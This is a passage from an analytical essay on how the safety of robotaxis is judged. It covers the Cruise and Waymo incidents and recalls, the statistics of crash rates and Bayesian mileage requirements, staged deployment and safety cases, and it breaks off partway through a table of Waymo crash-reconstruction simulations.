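Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet that drove 5 million miles would have had a 5% to 39% chance of even one such collision. By the zero-failure rule, ruling out such a fault would take 30 million to 300 million miles without one. Even at the higher frequency, the fault would cause about 0.1 such collisions per million miles, less than half of Waymo's human benchmark of 0.21 for serious-injury crashes. A company could therefore have this fault in every car and still report a lower rate of serious crashes than human drivers.

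Proofs about driving are usually meant to show that a car never causes a collision, so they don't cover what it should do after another driver causes one. Engineers could have added a rule that the car must not move after hitting a person until someone has checked underneath it. But they would have had to think of that situation first, and a car that stays stopped in fast traffic creates other dangers. A proof that the software followed Cruise's actual rule could have succeeded, because the software misclassified the impact and then followed the rule for that type of impact.

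Cruise met regulators the day after the crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying, among other things, that the company had not disclosed the dragging in that meeting, which Cruise acknowledged. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had tried to send a full 45-second video, but that only part of it got through because of "internet connectivity issues", Electrek (2024) reported. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

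NHTSA found that two of Cruise's written crash reports also left out what happened after the impact. In a consent order, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million and confirmed that it had added missing details to four reports. It also agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. A crash count based on the federal files would have included this crash either way, but the incomplete descriptions hid the defect.

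### Stopped school buses

The school-bus fault began with a software update, released on 20 August 2025, that changed how Waymo's cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. The cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, so the car drove past while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

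Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists no collisions but 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November. Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, then decided on 2 December to conduct a recall.

Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles when NHTSA opened its first investigation in October, but the miles driven before the new release could not have revealed this fault. The cars were driving about 2 million miles a week, so 12 citations in two months is one per 1.4 million miles, about as often as a Waymo is in a crash that injures someone. None of these violations appears in the crash statistics, because none involved a collision.

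Waymo's own monitoring found a case on 22 September, within days of the wide release, that the company later identified as the first. According to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, NHTSA began with a single media report about a Waymo in Atlanta. It thought earlier cases were highly likely given how far the fleet had driven.

The update did not end the violations. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils. The car's software prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary NTSB report, describes the incident but does not yet give a probable cause. But the wrong answer is a different failure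 from the one in the recall, and correcting the car's predictions could not have prevented it.

Talk1370 reported that the NTSB later added another Austin case, from 25 March, to its investigation. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the fix had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA has not concluded that the fix failed. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, but that period includes the summer holidays, when far fewer school buses run.

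Formal verification could have helped more in this case than in the other three. "Stay stopped while the stop arm is out" is a short, precise rule, and the software broke it because it prioritized keeping out of the way. If Waymo had expressed both rules in a formal model, a model checker could have found the conflict before release. But the check would still have assumed that the car knows it is facing a school bus with its signals on, and in January that assumption failed because the remote assistant gave the wrong answer.

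### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's construction-zone recall covers 3,871 vehicles and software dating back to March 2022. The cars could enter a closed part of a freeway and keep driving at speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the first three groups of incidents below. The dates and details of the November incident come from AP's account in The Straits Times, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways, saying they pose an "imminent hazard"*, and from CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

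| Date in 2026 | Waymos | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | 5 | The same, also in Phoenix |
| 18 May | 7 | Drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 5 November | 3 | Entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California |

After the April incidents, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures. It restricted freeway driving again after the May incidents, and on 16 June began installing software that recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it might be in one. Freeway service resumed on 25 June. The Burlingame incident came 19 weeks later, so a long period without incidents after a fix is weak evidence that the fix is complete, particularly when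 nobody outside the company knows how many construction zones the cars encountered in that time.

On 6 November another Waymo tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Five days later the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on California freeways until it shows it has corrected the problems. Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the company has also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, though it is still testing there with trained specialists behind the wheel.

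Waymo's crash statistics could not have given much warning, because its published comparison leaves out freeways, and miles driven on city streets are weak evidence of how a car behaves at a freeway closure. The warning came instead from the individual failures in the April incidents.

Waymo gives two causes. Sometimes the software recognised the construction zone but gave avoiding other hazards a higher priority. Engineers could find that error with a model of the car's decisions, as with the school buses. At other times the software failed to recognise the zone. To rule that out by proof, engineers would need to define what every construction zone looks like to the car's sensors, which is as hard as doing the same for pedestrians.

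### The same fault in every car

A common-cause failure occurs when several supposedly separate machines fail for the same reason. A bad batch of brake parts affects only some cars. In the recalls of Cruise's collision software and of Waymo's school-bus and construction-zone software, the companies estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) gives the same figure for an earlier recall of 1,212 vehicles.

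A thousand robotaxis therefore don't provide a thousand independent tests of the software. Their miles are informative about common situations because they meet different streets and traffic, but if they all reach the same badly marked closure on the same night, they may all make the same mistake. The table shows 16 vehicles entering construction zones on four days. If those were 16 independent events, the 95% interval for the underlying rate would run from about 0.6 to 1.6 times the observed rate. If each day counts as a single event, the interval widens to 0.3–2.6 times the observed rate.

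Shared software also makes faults faster to correct. Waymo installed its school-bus fix across its whole fleet in 12 days, whereas no one can correct a habit in every human driver. But updates also spread new faults quickly. The August 2025 release put the school-bus fault into thousands of cars within weeks.

Companies can also respond by narrowing the conditions in which the cars drive. In 2026 Waymo recalled its software because cars on faster roads might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. NHTSA reports that Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix. These restrictions can reduce the risk before engineers fix the fault, as long as the company can tell when the dangerous conditions are present.

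### A low crash rate with a serious exception

Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, according to an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The falling rate is consistent with the DMV's order, because an average can improve while a rare type of failure continues.

A robotaxi that wrongly passed one in ten stopped school buses could still look far safer than a human driver in average crash rates. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles and that one in every 1,000 violations seriously injures a child. The violations would then cause one serious injury per 100 million miles. Adding that to Waymo's record would reduce its advantage in serious-injury crashes from 95% to about 90%, and would raise its rate for all injury crashes only from 0.67 to 0.68 per million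 miles.

In Texas, a driver who passes a school bus showing its signals breaks the law even if the road is empty and no child is hurt. The DMV likewise acted on the danger to construction workers, although no Waymo had collided with a worker. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses improperly and still decided to conduct a recall.

There is also a moral reason for this. An average lets a company offset a danger to one group with benefits to another. Fewer rear-end collisions for commuters can make up for a greater risk to children getting off a bus, even though the children have not agreed to that exchange. Repeated failures matter too, because a company that keeps operating after the first ones knows about a danger it might not have foreseen.

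One objection to restricting robotaxis is that it may increase total harm by sending passengers back to human drivers, who crash more often. On city streets, this is a serious argument against a general ban, and the DMV left Waymo's service there unchanged. On freeways, there isn't enough evidence to support it, because Waymo says it has driven too few miles there to compare its crash rate with that of human drivers.

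### Human drivers pass school buses too

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was confident that its cars were safer than human drivers around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). The Austin case from 12 January gives his claim some support. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and human drivers committed five of the six violations, four before the Waymo passed the bus and one after.

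Austin's school district has reported thousands of violations involving stopped school buses in the school year, the vast majority by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet. The district counted about two dozen by Waymos up to January. These counts do not show which group fails more often, because there are far more human drivers. If humans had committed 5,000 violations and Waymos 20, Waymos would account for about 0.4% of the total. They would be doing better than humans only if they made up more than 0.4% of the vehicles that met a stopped school bus, and nobody has published that share.

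Even if Waymos have the lower rate, comparing rates does not account for how a fault in the fleet's software repeats wherever the same conditions arise until someone repairs it. Drivers who pass a bus out of impatience can choose differently next time, and one driver's impatience does not spread to the others. But a successful software repair could prevent every repetition, so comparing present failure rates may understate what a company can achieve. The incidents after November 2025 are a reason to demand evidence that a repair has succeeded.

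### What case reports leave out

These cases came to light partly because people or cameras happened to be watching. The Austin bus had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms, and NHTSA's inquiry started with media coverage from Atlanta. The Los Angeles Unified School District told Education Week that it had no documented violations, and other districts did not reply. The Los Angeles answer could mean that Waymos stopped properly there, or that nobody recorded the times they didn't. A failure caught on dramatic video also attracts more attention than one on an empty street, even if both have the same cause.

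Some of the most detailed explanations come from companies, such as the manufacturer's account of a defect in a recall report. The Cruise case shows why outsiders need to check these accounts against videos and other records. The NTSB works independently, but Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects its final report to take 12 to 24 months. Waymo will probably have changed its software many times by then.

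A single well-documented failure can disprove a claim that a car always stops for school buses, but it cannot show how often the car fails. To calculate that rate, investigators need to know how many times the cars met a stopped bus and how many times they passed one. Waymo's driving logs should contain most of those encounters. If the company published the totals for each software version, outsiders could see whether the rate fell after the November 2025 fix. Cameras on the buses could supply the same figures for human drivers.

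## Combining proofs and road miles in one calculation

Regulators deciding whether to approve a driverless car may have its road record, proofs about its control rules, simulation results and reports of faults the company has repaired. The zero-failure rule uses only the road record. It requires 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a car is no deadlier than human drivers. The required distance is the same whether the car has a verified emergency-braking system or its developers barely tested the car.

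Bayesian inference can use the other evidence too. An assessor starts with a prior, a probability for each possible failure rate based on everything known before road testing. The assessor then raises the probability of the rates that fit the road record well and lowers that of the others, which gives the posterior. If the posterior puts 95% of the probability on rates below the human one, the assessor can say that the car is 95% likely to be safer than human drivers, a conclusion the zero-failure rule cannot support.

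### Why a convenient prior can decide the result

Few assessors could justify a probability for every possible failure rate, so many use a standard formula. The uniform prior treats every probability of a fatal crash per mile, from zero to one, as equally likely. This implies a 50% chance that the car would have a fatal crash in at least half of the miles it drove, so the prior is less neutral than it sounds. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on values near zero and near one.

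An assessor who starts from the uniform prior needs 275 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence, while one who starts from the Jeffreys prior needs 176 million. The difference of almost 100 million miles comes entirely from the choice of prior.

The choice of prior matters much less when many failures have been observed. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied both priors to a fleet with 43 deaths and a claimed death rate 20% below that of human drivers. Supporting the claim required 6.40 billion miles under one prior and 6.33 billion under the other, a difference of about 1%. Companies want approval long before their fleets have that many deaths, so the choice of prior still matters in practice.

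Zhao and colleagues recommend conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the lowest confidence that any of those priors gives. A company therefore cannot raise the reported confidence by adding unjustified details to the prior.

### How 275 million miles become 69 million

In the main example, the assessor is 90% sure, before any road testing, that the car meets an engineering goal of one-hundredth of the human death rate, or about one death per 9.2 billion miles. The assessor has no view about how the 90% divides among the rates that meet the goal, or how the other 10% divides among those that miss it.

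A sceptic could accept the 90% probability that the car meets the goal but choose every other assumption to make the car look as bad as possible. The human rate is p, the goal is g and the number of clean miles is n. At a failure rate of x, the chance of a clean record is e^(−xn), which falls as x rises. The sceptic therefore puts all of the 90% exactly at g, because g makes a clean record less likely than any other rate that meets the goal.

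Any part of the 10% that lies between g and p would support the claim that the car is no deadlier than human drivers, so the sceptic moves all of it above p. The best place for it is just above p, where a clean record is most likely among the rates that break the claim. The least favourable prior therefore has only two points. If w is the prior confidence that the car meets its goal, the confidence C after n clean miles is

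C = we^(−gn) / [we^(−gn) + (1 − w)e^(−pn)]

Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. Setting C to 0.95 and solving for n gives

n = ln[19(1 − w)/w] / (p − g)

For w = 0.9, the logarithm is 0.747 and p − g is 1.079 × 10⁻⁸, so n is 69 million miles. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour, and the clean record only has to raise them to 19 to 1. An assessor who is only 10% sure starts with odds of 9 to 1 against and needs 476 million miles.

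| Prior confidence that the car meets its goal | Factor by which the odds must rise | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 171 | 476 million |
| 50% | 19 | 273 million |
| 80% | 4.75 | 144 million |
| 90% | 2.1 | 69 million |
| 95% | 1 | 0 |

At about 50% prior confidence, the method requires nearly as much driving as the zero-failure rule. At 95%, it requires no driving, because the assessor was already confident enough in the claim.

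When the goal is far below the claim, its exact size matters much less than the strength of the belief. If the goal were a tenth of the human rate instead of a hundredth, the required mileage would rise only from 69 million to 76 million. If the goal were just 20% below the human rate, the requirement would rise to 343 million miles, more than under the zero-failure rule, because a clean record would be almost as likely at the claimed rate as at the goal and would do little to distinguish them.

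These beliefs cannot support any claim stricter than the goal. Suppose the company says its car is 200 times safer than human drivers. The assessor believes only that the rate is probably at or below one-hundredth of the human rate, so the sceptic can put all of the 90% at exactly one-hundredth. The stricter claim then has a probability of zero, and no amount of clean driving can raise it.

This is consistent, but it can produce absurd results. At the goal rate, a fleet would have about 109 deaths in a trillion miles. If the fleet had none, most people would conclude that the car was safer than its goal, but the method would still give no confidence in that. An assessor can avoid this by stating further beliefs about lower rates, but needs evidence for those too.

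### What a death does to the calculation

After a death, the sceptic changes the prior by moving the 90% from the goal down to the lowest death rate the assessor considers possible, because a death is least likely at that rate. Zhao and colleagues set this rate at one death per 10¹⁵ miles, to allow for events such as a tyre failure that perfect software could not prevent.

Suppose a fleet drives 69 million miles without a death and then has one. By their formula, confidence that the fleet is no deadlier than human drivers falls from 95% to about two in a million. To return to 95%, the fleet would need a total of 1.56 billion miles with no further deaths, compared with 435 million under the classical rule for one death. With two deaths, the totals are 3.04 billion and 578 million. In their own example with 43 deaths, the method requires 78.9 billion miles, about 12 times as many as a uniform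 prior requires.

These totals depend heavily on the floor. At one death per 10¹⁵ miles, all American driving would produce one death in more than 300 years, a rate that seems too low for mechanical failures alone. The next table shows the same calculation for one death with other floors.

| Lowest death rate considered possible | Total miles needed after one death |
|---|---|
| One per 10¹⁵ miles | 1.56 billion |
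| One per 10¹² miles | 920 million |
| The goal itself, one per 9.2 billion miles | 500 million |

The floor has no effect on the result until a death is recorded, so an assessor could choose it carelessly and learn only then that it matters.

Koopman makes a similar point about deaths without using a prior. In the Center for Auto Safety's *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*, he says a company needs about 300 million miles for 95% confidence and that a fatality the next day would undo all of it. That overstates the loss under the classical calculation, where confidence would fall from 96% to 84%, but it is accurate for an assessor who had relied on a strong prior belief and a very low floor.

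### When the log does not say what failed

In August 2026, Salako and Muhammad showed in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that even this method can give overly optimistic results if the records lack detail. Their example is a runtime monitor that either allows or overrides each action the driving software proposes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger, but a log without enough detail may record only that it failed.

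The assessor is 90% sure that the monitor makes fewer than 1.09 errors in 10 billion decisions. As long as it makes none, the log's lack of detail doesn't affect that confidence. If the monitor makes its first error after about 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor with a coarse log would need roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to regain the lost confidence. An assessor who knows which kind of error it was would need about 10 trillion. A thousand cars, each making ten such decisions a second, day and night, would take 12 days to make 10 billion decisions and 32 years to make 10 trillion.

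Knowing which kind of error occurred can make the assessor more cautious. If the monitor missed a danger, the sceptic can suppose that a good monitor's rare errors would nearly all be false alarms, which makes the miss strong evidence that this monitor is not good. The figure of 10 trillion assumes that each kind of error has a probability of at least one in 10¹⁵. Without that assumption, the sceptic can suppose that a good monitor never misses a danger, and no number of correct decisions restores any confidence.

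Salako and Muhammad repeat the calculation for every combination of errors that might be hidden in the log and use the lowest result. They call their reliability targets illustrative and do not convert them into crashes per mile. They assume that people can label each decision correctly, which is hard when the monitor intervenes. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, someone has to work out whether the car would have crashed otherwise.

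Their paper also tests the assumption that decisions are independent. If the assessor has any doubt about it, a long enough run without failures starts to lower the worst-case confidence, because a poor monitor may be in a long spell of easy conditions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), which also allows for related tests, finds that confidence can keep growing towards certainty if the record includes some failures, presumably because they help show that the tests were not all easy.

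### Moving to a new version or city

Some of a company's road miles were usually driven with older software or in other cities. Zhao and colleagues consider a version A that has driven 69 million miles without a death and a new version B that is probably no worse. The assessor is 90% sure that A meets the goal and wants 95% confidence that B is no deadlier than human drivers. The same calculation applies when one car moves from city A to city B.

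If B is certainly no worse than A, it needs no additional miles. If the assessor is 99% sure of this, B needs about 19 million clean miles of its own. At 80%, B needs about 170 million by the paper's reading of its graph, or 177 million by its formula.

The last figure looks paradoxical because A needed only 69 million miles with no prior evidence, while B needs far more despite A's clean record and an 80% chance that B is at least as safe as A. An assessor might therefore want to discard everything known about A and start again.

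That would be a mistake, because A's 69 million miles depended on the 90% belief that it met its goal, and the assessor has no such belief about B. All the assessor knows about B comes through A. If A meets the goal with 90% probability and B is no worse than A with 80% probability, the assessor can be sure only that both are true with at least 70% probability. Starting from that 70% and with no evidence from A, B would need 194 million miles. A's record reduces that by only about 17 million miles.

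| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Least confidence that B meets the goal | Miles B needs without A's record | Miles B needs after A's 69 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 69 million | 0 |
| 99% | 89% | 79 million | 19 million |
| 80% | 70% | 194 million | 177 million |

A's miles help so little in the last row because a sceptic can always suggest that A is almost perfect and B is slightly deadlier than human drivers. A's clean record is what we would expect in that case, so only B's own miles can reduce the doubt.

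More driving by A can even increase the number of miles B needs. At 80% confidence, B's requirement never falls below about 160 million miles, however far A drives. It rises to about 258 million after A has driven 10 billion clean miles, because such a long record suggests that A is much better than its goal, which is consistent with the sceptic's explanation.

Waymo's totals of 92.1 million miles in Phoenix and 8.6 million in Atlanta can give a rough idea of what this means for a new city, if we assume there were no deaths in either. (The Phoenix area has had at least one.) An assessor who had the same 90% belief about Phoenix, and was 99% sure that Atlanta was no more dangerous than Phoenix, would have 95% confidence that the cars in Atlanta were no deadlier than human drivers. If the assessor were only 80% sure, that confidence would fall to 76%. Human crash rates differ so much between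 cities that even 80% might be hard to defend for some moves to a new city.

Waymo's school-bus fault is a reason not to assume that a software update makes nothing worse. Zhao and colleagues also reject the argument that a long run of improvements shows that the latest update is an improvement too. The latest update may break the trend, and a forecast based on that trend would not reveal this until the next failure.

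The second paper from August 2026, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), applies the idea to a car that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. The assessor is 80% sure that the car fails in fewer than one in 10,000 traffic scenarios in each season, and 90% sure that it does no worse in summer. The second belief is based on a comparison in which 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer scenarios are adverse.

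The claim is that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and none from winter, the paper gives a confidence of 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 0.899. Those 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, so old evidence has some value, but much less than the same amount of new evidence.

Both confidence figures may be too high. The paper leaves out its proof, and priors that satisfy all of its stated conditions give 0.827 without the winter scenarios and no more than 0.847 with them. The comparison of seasons could also miss a risk, because summer has less rain and darkness but may bring more children and cyclists onto the street.

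### Where the 90% comes from

The required distance falls from 275 million to 69 million miles entirely because of the prior belief. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that conservative Bayesian inference could reduce testing to a feasible level if there is already relatively high confidence in the car. That condition is difficult to meet.

Waymo's record shows how much the result depends on the assessor's initial confidence. Cars that met the goal would have only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of being in two or more fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles, and Waymo's cars have been in at least two. An assessor could still hold the 90% belief about deaths the software causes, because other drivers appear to have caused both crashes. If leaving out such crashes halved the human benchmark, and the goal with it, an assessor who began 90% sure would now be 97% confident that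 Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. One who began 10% sure would be only 32% confident after the same miles.

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the figure on the record of earlier systems. If engineers had proved many similar systems free of dangerous faults, and long use had shown that 90% of them really were, they would have reason to start at 90% for the next one, perhaps with a deduction for doubts about the data. But Bertolino and Strigini found that almost nobody collects such statistics. Nobody could have them yet for whole cars, because confirming by road record alone that a single earlier model met a goal of one death per 9.2 billion miles would take about 27 billion miles without a death, a hundred times Waymo's total.

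Assessors can ask experts instead. Salako and Muhammad describe formal procedures for this, which the American nuclear industry's risk assessments have used where data were scarce. Experts look at the test results, the proofs and the developers' record, and say how surprised they would be by various failures. This lets others inspect the judgement, but Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that it does not uncover an existing correct probability. They recommend repeating the calculation with other defensible values. This check could easily change a decision, because the difference between 80% and 90% makes a difference of 75 million miles in the example above.

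A proof can justify high confidence in a narrow claim, such as the theorem about following distance. The 90% applies to a much broader claim about how often the whole car kills people for any reason. Suppose that meeting the goal depends on four independent conditions: the proof is correct, the specification covers every important danger, the physical assumptions hold, and perception is accurate enough. If the four conditions are equally likely, each needs a probability of more than 97% for the combined probability to reach 90%.

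Perception is the hardest of the four to support. Error-free tests on a few thousand images rule out only fairly frequent errors. Showing a death rate of one per 9.2 billion miles requires far stronger evidence, unless other parts of the car catch nearly all of the errors that matter.

Zhao and colleagues therefore hope to rely on a simple safety system that is separate from the learned software and can stop the car. Engineers can verify such a system by conventional methods. In slides, Strigini (2021) accepts that a simple monitor might never miss a danger, but says that the reasoning behind this conclusion may contain mistakes and that the conclusion is less likely to be true in a complex environment. A monitor's value also depends on which dangerous situations the driving software creates. If engineers retrain that software, a monitor that handled the old errors well may handle new ones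 badly, even though the proof about the monitor is still correct.

A proof can therefore supply only part of the 90%. Zhao and colleagues say more research is needed on how to support prior beliefs strong enough for driverless cars.

### The dispute over staged deployment

Companies often start with a few cars and add more while nothing goes wrong. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) work out how much expansion a clean record can justify. They call the process bootstrapping because a little confidence permits some driving, which, if it is safe, builds the confidence for more.

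They ask a more modest question than whether the car's death rate is below the human one, which is whether the fleet will get through its next period of operation without a mishap. Suppose there is a probability P that the self-driving system has no dangerous faults. If it does have faults, let s be the chance that it would have survived its operation so far. The chance that it will survive k times as much again is

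[P + (1 − P)sᵏ⁺¹] / [P + (1 − P)s]

The sceptic chooses the value of s that makes this smallest. With P = 0.92 and k = 5, s is about 0.7 and the result is 95%. So if we start with 92% confidence and a fleet of constant size completes one year without a mishap, we can be 95% confident that it will complete another five without one.

This sceptic assumes a different failure rate from the one in the earlier calculation, where the bad possibility was a rate just above the human one. Zhao and colleagues warn that the worst prior for one question is not the worst for another, so reusing it gives an answer that is too optimistic.

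Fleet growth shortens the safe period. If a company adds cars at a steady rate from zero, its total mileage grows with the square of time. The total reaches six times the first year's mileage after √6, or 2.45, years, so one clean year justifies only about 1.45 more. If the company quadruples production after five years, the period for which it has 95% confidence drops from 7.2 years to 4.5 and takes about three years to recover. A company could use these figures to slow its expansion whenever the period became too short.

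Koopman rejects this kind of reasoning as a basis for safety. In a 2022 talk, *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance*, he argued that expanding deployment because the miles so far were free of incidents exposes other road users to undue risk. He saw the same problem in arguments that rely on a system being "probably perfect" and in releasing updates in phases. He proposed bootstrapping on the safety case, the structured argument that the car is safe enough, instead of on vehicle testing.

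An example from Bishop and colleagues shows why he might worry. Their assessor is 80% sure that a car's accident rate is at most one per 100 million kilometres and wants 90% confidence of no mishap during testing. Under these conditions, the cars may drive a further three times the distance they have already completed. The company runs one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third, each covering 10,000 kilometres a month. After those 130,000 kilometres without a mishap, it may run the nine cars for another 4.3 months. But a car 100 times more dangerous than the limit would have an 88% chance of covering the same distance without a mishap. The clean record is therefore weak evidence that the car meets the limit, and the permission to continue rests almost entirely on the assessor's initial 80% confidence.

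Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that confidence in far more driving than anyone has observed must come mostly from what people believed beforehand, and they recall how wrong such beliefs have been. The early Space Shuttle software, for example, had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly.

They defend the method on the grounds that it limits the risk if the prior belief is sound. If 92% confidence that the self-driving system has no dangerous faults is justified, the chance that it ever causes a mishap is at most 8%, however long the fleet operates. But if only 50% confidence is justified, the chance of a mishap in the next five periods could be as high as 35%, while the company believes it is 5%. Pedestrians would bear much of that extra risk.

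They also say the method suits machines such as trucks in a mine, which do a well-understood job in a controlled place and rarely change. For cars sold to the public, they think it could help only early on, between updates or when the company can show that an update has not reduced safety. A single mishap removes all confidence, and the method as it stands cannot restore it.

Koopman's position is closer to that of Bishop and colleagues than his objection suggests. They thank him for comments on their paper and present their calculation as part of the kind of continually updated safety argument he favours. The two sides disagree about whether a clean early record is a reason to expand. The calculations support Koopman where the initial belief is weak, since the first miles do little to correct it. His alternative could stop a company from expanding after a run of luck, but someone would still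 have to judge whether the safety case was good enough for the first driverless mile.

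## Safety cases, simulation and official approval

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can bring together a theorem about braking, a set of camera tests and a review of how a company handles incidents, even though no formula combines all three. In *Building a credible case for safety*, Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues describe Waymo's safety case as a formal way to explain how a company decides that a car is safe enough for public roads without a human driver.

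### A small example

Engineers often build a safety case from claims, evidence and the reasoning that connects them. In *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) point out that a claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague for evidence to support directly. Engineers therefore divide it into narrower subclaims until evidence can support or refute each one.

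Suppose a company claims that its car poses no unreasonable risk in one city district, at up to 45 miles per hour, in dry weather or light rain. The company might support this claim with four subclaims.

| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Control: the car keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead | Proof of the following-distance rule, and brake tests on dry and wet roads |
| Perception: the car detects other road users and never overestimates a gap by more than 5 metres | Labelled images, track tests, and road measurements checked against a more accurate instrument |
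| Operating limits: the car notices heavy rain or the edge of the district and stops somewhere safe | Simulated weather and staged tests |
| Monitoring: the company finds new dangers in service and acts on them quickly | Incident reviews, past repairs, and a named person with authority to ground the fleet |

The company also has to show that the four subclaims together are enough to support the main one. Bloomfield and colleagues call this kind of statement a side claim. They say outlines often omit side claims to save space, but a real case has to state and justify them. Here the side claim is false, because none of the four subclaims covers what the car does after a collision, which is when Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian.

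A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a recording of the car overestimating a gap by 8 metres. An undercutting defeater removes the reason for believing the claim without showing that it is false. For example, if the company ran all its perception tests in dry weather, nobody knows whether the 5-metre limit holds in rain.

In the earlier following-distance example, the car needed a true gap of 40.4 metres and kept a measured gap of 45.4 metres to allow for sensor error. If rain raised the error to 8 metres, the true gap could be as small as 37.4 metres, and in the worst case the car would hit the one in front at about 11 miles per hour. The proof would still be correct and the brake tests would still be valid, but the safety case as a whole would fail. The company could run the missing wet-weather tests or withdraw the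 cars when it rains, but driving more miles in dry weather would not help.

### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo describes its public crash data as "retrospective validation" and says it judges readiness through its safety case. The company needs both because a new release has no road record when someone has to decide whether it may carry passengers.

Waymo bases its deployment decisions on twelve criteria. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) presents them as a way to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptably low, and acknowledges that the industry has no agreed method for doing this. In *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (CleanTechnica, 2025), the company says that no single measure is enough. Each criterion guides both the approval and the wider safety case, which includes evidence about the company's procedures. Waymo goes through this process before entering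 a new area, adopting a new vehicle or making a major software upgrade, according to Future Transport News' *Waymo details criteria for safe deployment of autonomous vehicles*.

The safety case groups hazards by whether they concern the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour or the running of the service. After approval, Waymo keeps checking whether the cars meet the measures it used in that decision, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020).

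Outsiders can check Waymo's crash comparison against the federal reports and read the criteria and the reasoning behind them. But Waymo has published its method rather than a completed safety case for a particular release, so outsiders cannot see how close a version came to failing or whether anyone inside the company objected.

Waymo published its criteria in June 2025 and released the software with the school-bus fault on 20 August. If the company treated that release as a major upgrade, its process missed the fault, but if it treated the release as minor, the full process may not have applied. These explanations call for different remedies, and the public documents do not show which is right.

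The standard also leaves room for judgement. Waymo aims for the "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase that ISO 26262, a standard for vehicle electronics, also uses. ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk by reference to society's moral concepts. Engineers can estimate how often a car will injure someone, but their training doesn't equip them to decide how many injuries society should accept. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes readiness as an assessment of the risk left over in a new deployment. All nine authors worked for Waymo, so the company both wrote the test and decides whether its cars pass.

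### What simulation and staged tests add

A car might drive for years before a child runs out from behind a van just in front of it. Engineers can stage that event on a test track with a dummy, or simulate it thousands of times with different speeds and distances. Waymo uses both methods, along with driving on public roads, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020).

In a study cited in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo's researchers reconstructed 72 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from between 2008 and 2017, leaving out those in conditions where the company's cars did not operate. They then ran 91 simulations in which Waymo's software replaced one of the human drivers.

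| Driver replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash made less severe | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one who started the conflict | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
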